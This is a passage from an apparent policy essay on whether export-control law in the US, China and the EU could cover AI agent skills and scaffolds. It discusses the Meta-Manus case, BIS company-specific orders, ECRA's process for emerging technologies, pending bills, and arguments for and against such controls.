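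The Meta-Manus case began under technology-export law and ended under investment law, so it is weak evidence that an agent's scaffold was a restricted technology. It is better evidence that Chinese officials will still claim authority over a company that has moved abroad. According to the International Bar Association's *The Meta-Manus deal*, they consider where a company developed its core technology and where its key people have ties, not just where its holding company is registered.

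Cancelling the deal was also difficult. Capital Brief cites reports that Meta had begun building Manus into its own tools, that Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and that departing investors had already received their money. The parties can return shares and money, but Meta's engineers would still know how the agent works. An investment review also happens only when somebody buys into a company, so it would not have applied if a Manus engineer had simply emailed the scaffold to Meta.

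#### The European Union

The EU's dual-use rules, in Regulation 2021/821, are closer to the US control list than to China's catalogue. They have a common list with detailed technical descriptions, and national authorities issue the licences. Making controlled software or technology available online to someone outside the EU is an export, but the regulation has no general rule like the US one on deemed exports, so a firm in Munich can normally let an American employee there read controlled turbine rules without an export licence. The regulation also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for repression or serious human rights violations. While the Biden administration was still considering its own controls on AI, the Washington think tank CEPA reported that the European Commission was finishing a risk assessment to decide whether to control AI exports.

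### Orders to single companies

BIS can avoid defining a class of files if it writes to one company about one file. An order might read:

> You need a licence to export, reexport or transfer Scaffold X, or any later version of it, to the following countries.

This could cover any of the firm's files that are subject to the EAR. BIS would still need the evidence required by the section it relied on, such as evidence of a risk that military intelligence would use the files. But it could act within days and control only the scaffold it was worried about, without burdening everyone who writes agent code.

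The main weakness of an order to one company is that it does not cover similar files elsewhere. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary on the June order against Anthropic, argues that the order's reversal showed how hard such a restriction is to sustain when others offer comparable capabilities. An order against a general scaffold would be even harder to defend, since free ones often work about as well. Restrictions on an unusual file would last longer, and the firm's turbine rules may be such a file, but they already need a licence.

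A company that receives an order also has no published standard to meet. The four members of Congress asked in their letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, what criteria the Commerce Department would use to lift the June restrictions, who would decide, and whether other developers would receive similar orders. If BIS orders a company to stop exporting a scaffold, the company can remove the feature it thinks BIS objected to, but it can't know whether it may resume exports until BIS tells it.

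The words "any later version" would also be a problem, because some agents rewrite their own scaffolds, and after a few hundred changes little of the original code may remain. If the order still applied, it would cover a program that BIS had never examined, but if it didn't, the company could escape the order by letting the agent rewrite its scaffold for a few days.

### What ECRA asks before a new control

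Section 4817 of ECRA sets out a process for controlling "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several departments identify them together, and the public must have a chance to comment. The process has to take account of three things:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology
- how a control might affect its development in the United States
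- how effective a control would be at limiting its spread abroad

Once the departments have identified a technology, the Commerce Department can control it by regulation or by interim measures. One example in the statute of an interim measure is informing a person that they need a licence. A letter to one company can therefore be lawful under this section, but the natural reading is that the process of identifying the technology comes first.

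The government must also propose the control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, officials may decide whether to continue it alone.

Foreign development weakens the case for controlling general skills and scaffolds, because foreign companies and researchers already write them. Manus's founders, for example, had built an agent good enough for Meta to buy. In one experiment, a Chinese open-weight model did almost as well with skills it had developed itself as with those from a closed American model. The case for controlling unpublished engineering knowledge is stronger, because a foreign firm may have nothing equivalent, but the list can already control that knowledge under the entry for the engine or other product it concerns.

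Such a control could seriously harm American companies. Under the deemed export rules, a firm would have to check which skills each foreign engineer could open, and an agent may edit the same skill many times in a night. A German competitor would have neither problem. An essay in Just Security against blanket bans on software exports says that controlling open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. Public skill collections would face the same problem if BIS stopped exempting published files.

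Effectiveness is the hardest test for text that anyone can copy instantly. The January 2025 rule put extra restrictions on any interface fast enough to let someone extract the weights within six months. For a 200-gigabyte model, that speed works out at:

```
200,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 12,700 bytes per second

time for a 20,000-byte skill to leave at the same rate
20,000 ÷ 12,700 ≈ 1.6 seconds
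```

A limit that delays the theft of model weights by six months would delay the theft of a skill by less than two seconds. An employee could also photograph the skill, or read it several times and write out the important parts from memory.

Some controls on text can still be useful. Companies keep some trade secrets for decades because few people know them and those people have reasons to keep quiet. A licence requirement gives them another reason. It also lets the government stop an openly negotiated sale to a foreign customer if the seller wants to obey the law. It would do much less to prevent theft, and would have almost no effect once the text was online.

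BIS would therefore struggle to justify an entry for skills and scaffolds in general under section 4817. It would have a better case for a narrow entry covering unpublished files that few people hold and foreign developers have not matched, such as one that sets out a very good method for writing exploits. The existing entry for technology to develop intrusion software may already cover that method.

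### Bills in Congress

Two bipartisan bills first introduced in 2024 would widen BIS's powers. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, the Remote Access Security Act would restrict remote access to advanced chips, and the ENFORCE Act would let BIS control exports of "covered" AI systems.

The remote access bill covers computing power, so emailing a skill would not require a licence under it. Passing it would still matter to the argument over hosted models, because Congress would be saying that the government can control foreigners' use of something on a server even when nobody sends them a copy. The bill was still pending in June 2026, when Mayer Brown cited it as a sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked the power to control such use. In November BIS partly addressed remote access under its existing powers by requiring licences for chips that data centres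 will use to serve Chinese-owned companies.

The ENFORCE Act could matter more to agent code, depending on what counts as a system. "AI system" often means the model together with its prompt, tools and scaffold. If the final law used the term that way, BIS could write one rule for the whole product without having to argue that each part was software or technology. If "system" meant only the weights, the law would change little for the firm.

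The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The policy of selling more American AI

The US government is also trying to increase exports of these products. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, directing the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. A package includes chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming. The government can help successful groups with finance and diplomacy, but they must still follow export controls.

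The applications in such a package would naturally include skills and scaffolds. Suppose an American group sells a hospital in Kenya an agent that handles patient records. The supplier might revise the agent's skills every week. If each revision needed a licence, the hospital could reasonably prefer a Chinese product, and one Commerce Department office would be delaying a sale that another was promoting.

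The United States has loosened some chip controls and tightened others. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) saw this as a sign that the government was more willing to manage China's access than to deny it. In November, BIS added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers would divert them. According to Morrison Foerster, the new requirements do not apply to chips for companies headquartered in the United States, if whoever exports or transfers the chips reports to BIS. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can.

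A control on skills would conflict less with the promotion policy if, like that policy, it depended on the recipient and the risk of diversion instead of applying worldwide. The Entity List and the rules on military intelligence already provide much of this kind of control for private software.

### The case for and against

The best argument for controlling these files is that they account for a growing share of what a model can do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that gains in AI no longer come just from raw computing power, but also from better algorithms and more efficient ways of running models. If so, controls on chips and weights miss much of what improves models. Chatham House instead concludes that laboratories in rival countries adapt to hardware controls. They could adapt to a control on skills much more easily, by writing their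 own.

Supporters can also argue that the EAR control a design rule for turbine cooling wherever it appears, so a skill containing that rule should not be treated differently just because it is written for a model. This is a good reason to apply the existing control-list entries to skills, but not to control skills on subjects the list doesn't cover.

Opponents of export controls mostly doubt that denying rivals the technology works. An August 2026 essay in Just Security accepts that export controls still impose costs and delays in areas such as chipmaking equipment. But it argues that they can no longer decide who leads in AI, because people around the world now improve models through open weights, fine-tuning and shared developer networks. A 2026 essay in Lawfare similarly calls it a fallacy that denying rivals American models keeps the United States ahead.

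These are strong arguments against a general control on skills and scaffolds, which spread through such networks, but weaker ones against a narrow control. A government can think that export controls will not decide who leads in AI and still forbid a company from sending a foreign army a working method for breaking into power stations.

Just Security's essay on blanket bans suggests assessing open models one by one. This may be feasible for the few models strong enough to cause concern, but it would not be for skills, since one registry study alone tested about 500 public ones and agents can write more in an afternoon.

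Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, takes a middle position on open-weight models. He argued in September 2026 that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", the places where a government can block something a user needs.

The same approach applies to a foreign team that has downloaded a strong model and wants to design turbine blades. The United States cannot take the weights back. It could refuse to sell the team advanced chips, but one chip may be enough to run the model. General skills and scaffolds are free online. The team still lacks unpublished design rules and test results, and people who know how to use them. American law already restricts exports of the most sensitive design rules. It also treats some help from American engineers as a controlled service if the work is for weapons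 or military intelligence.

The chokepoint is harder to find for a team that wants to break into computer networks. A hacking skill contains fewer secrets that only a company with years of test data could have, and a model can check by itself whether an exploit works. The team could therefore use a model to improve its own skill by trial and error, as models did in the spreadsheet and mathematics experiments. Restricting access to the best closed models might slow the team down more than restricting the export of any one skill, at least until someone published an equally good model.
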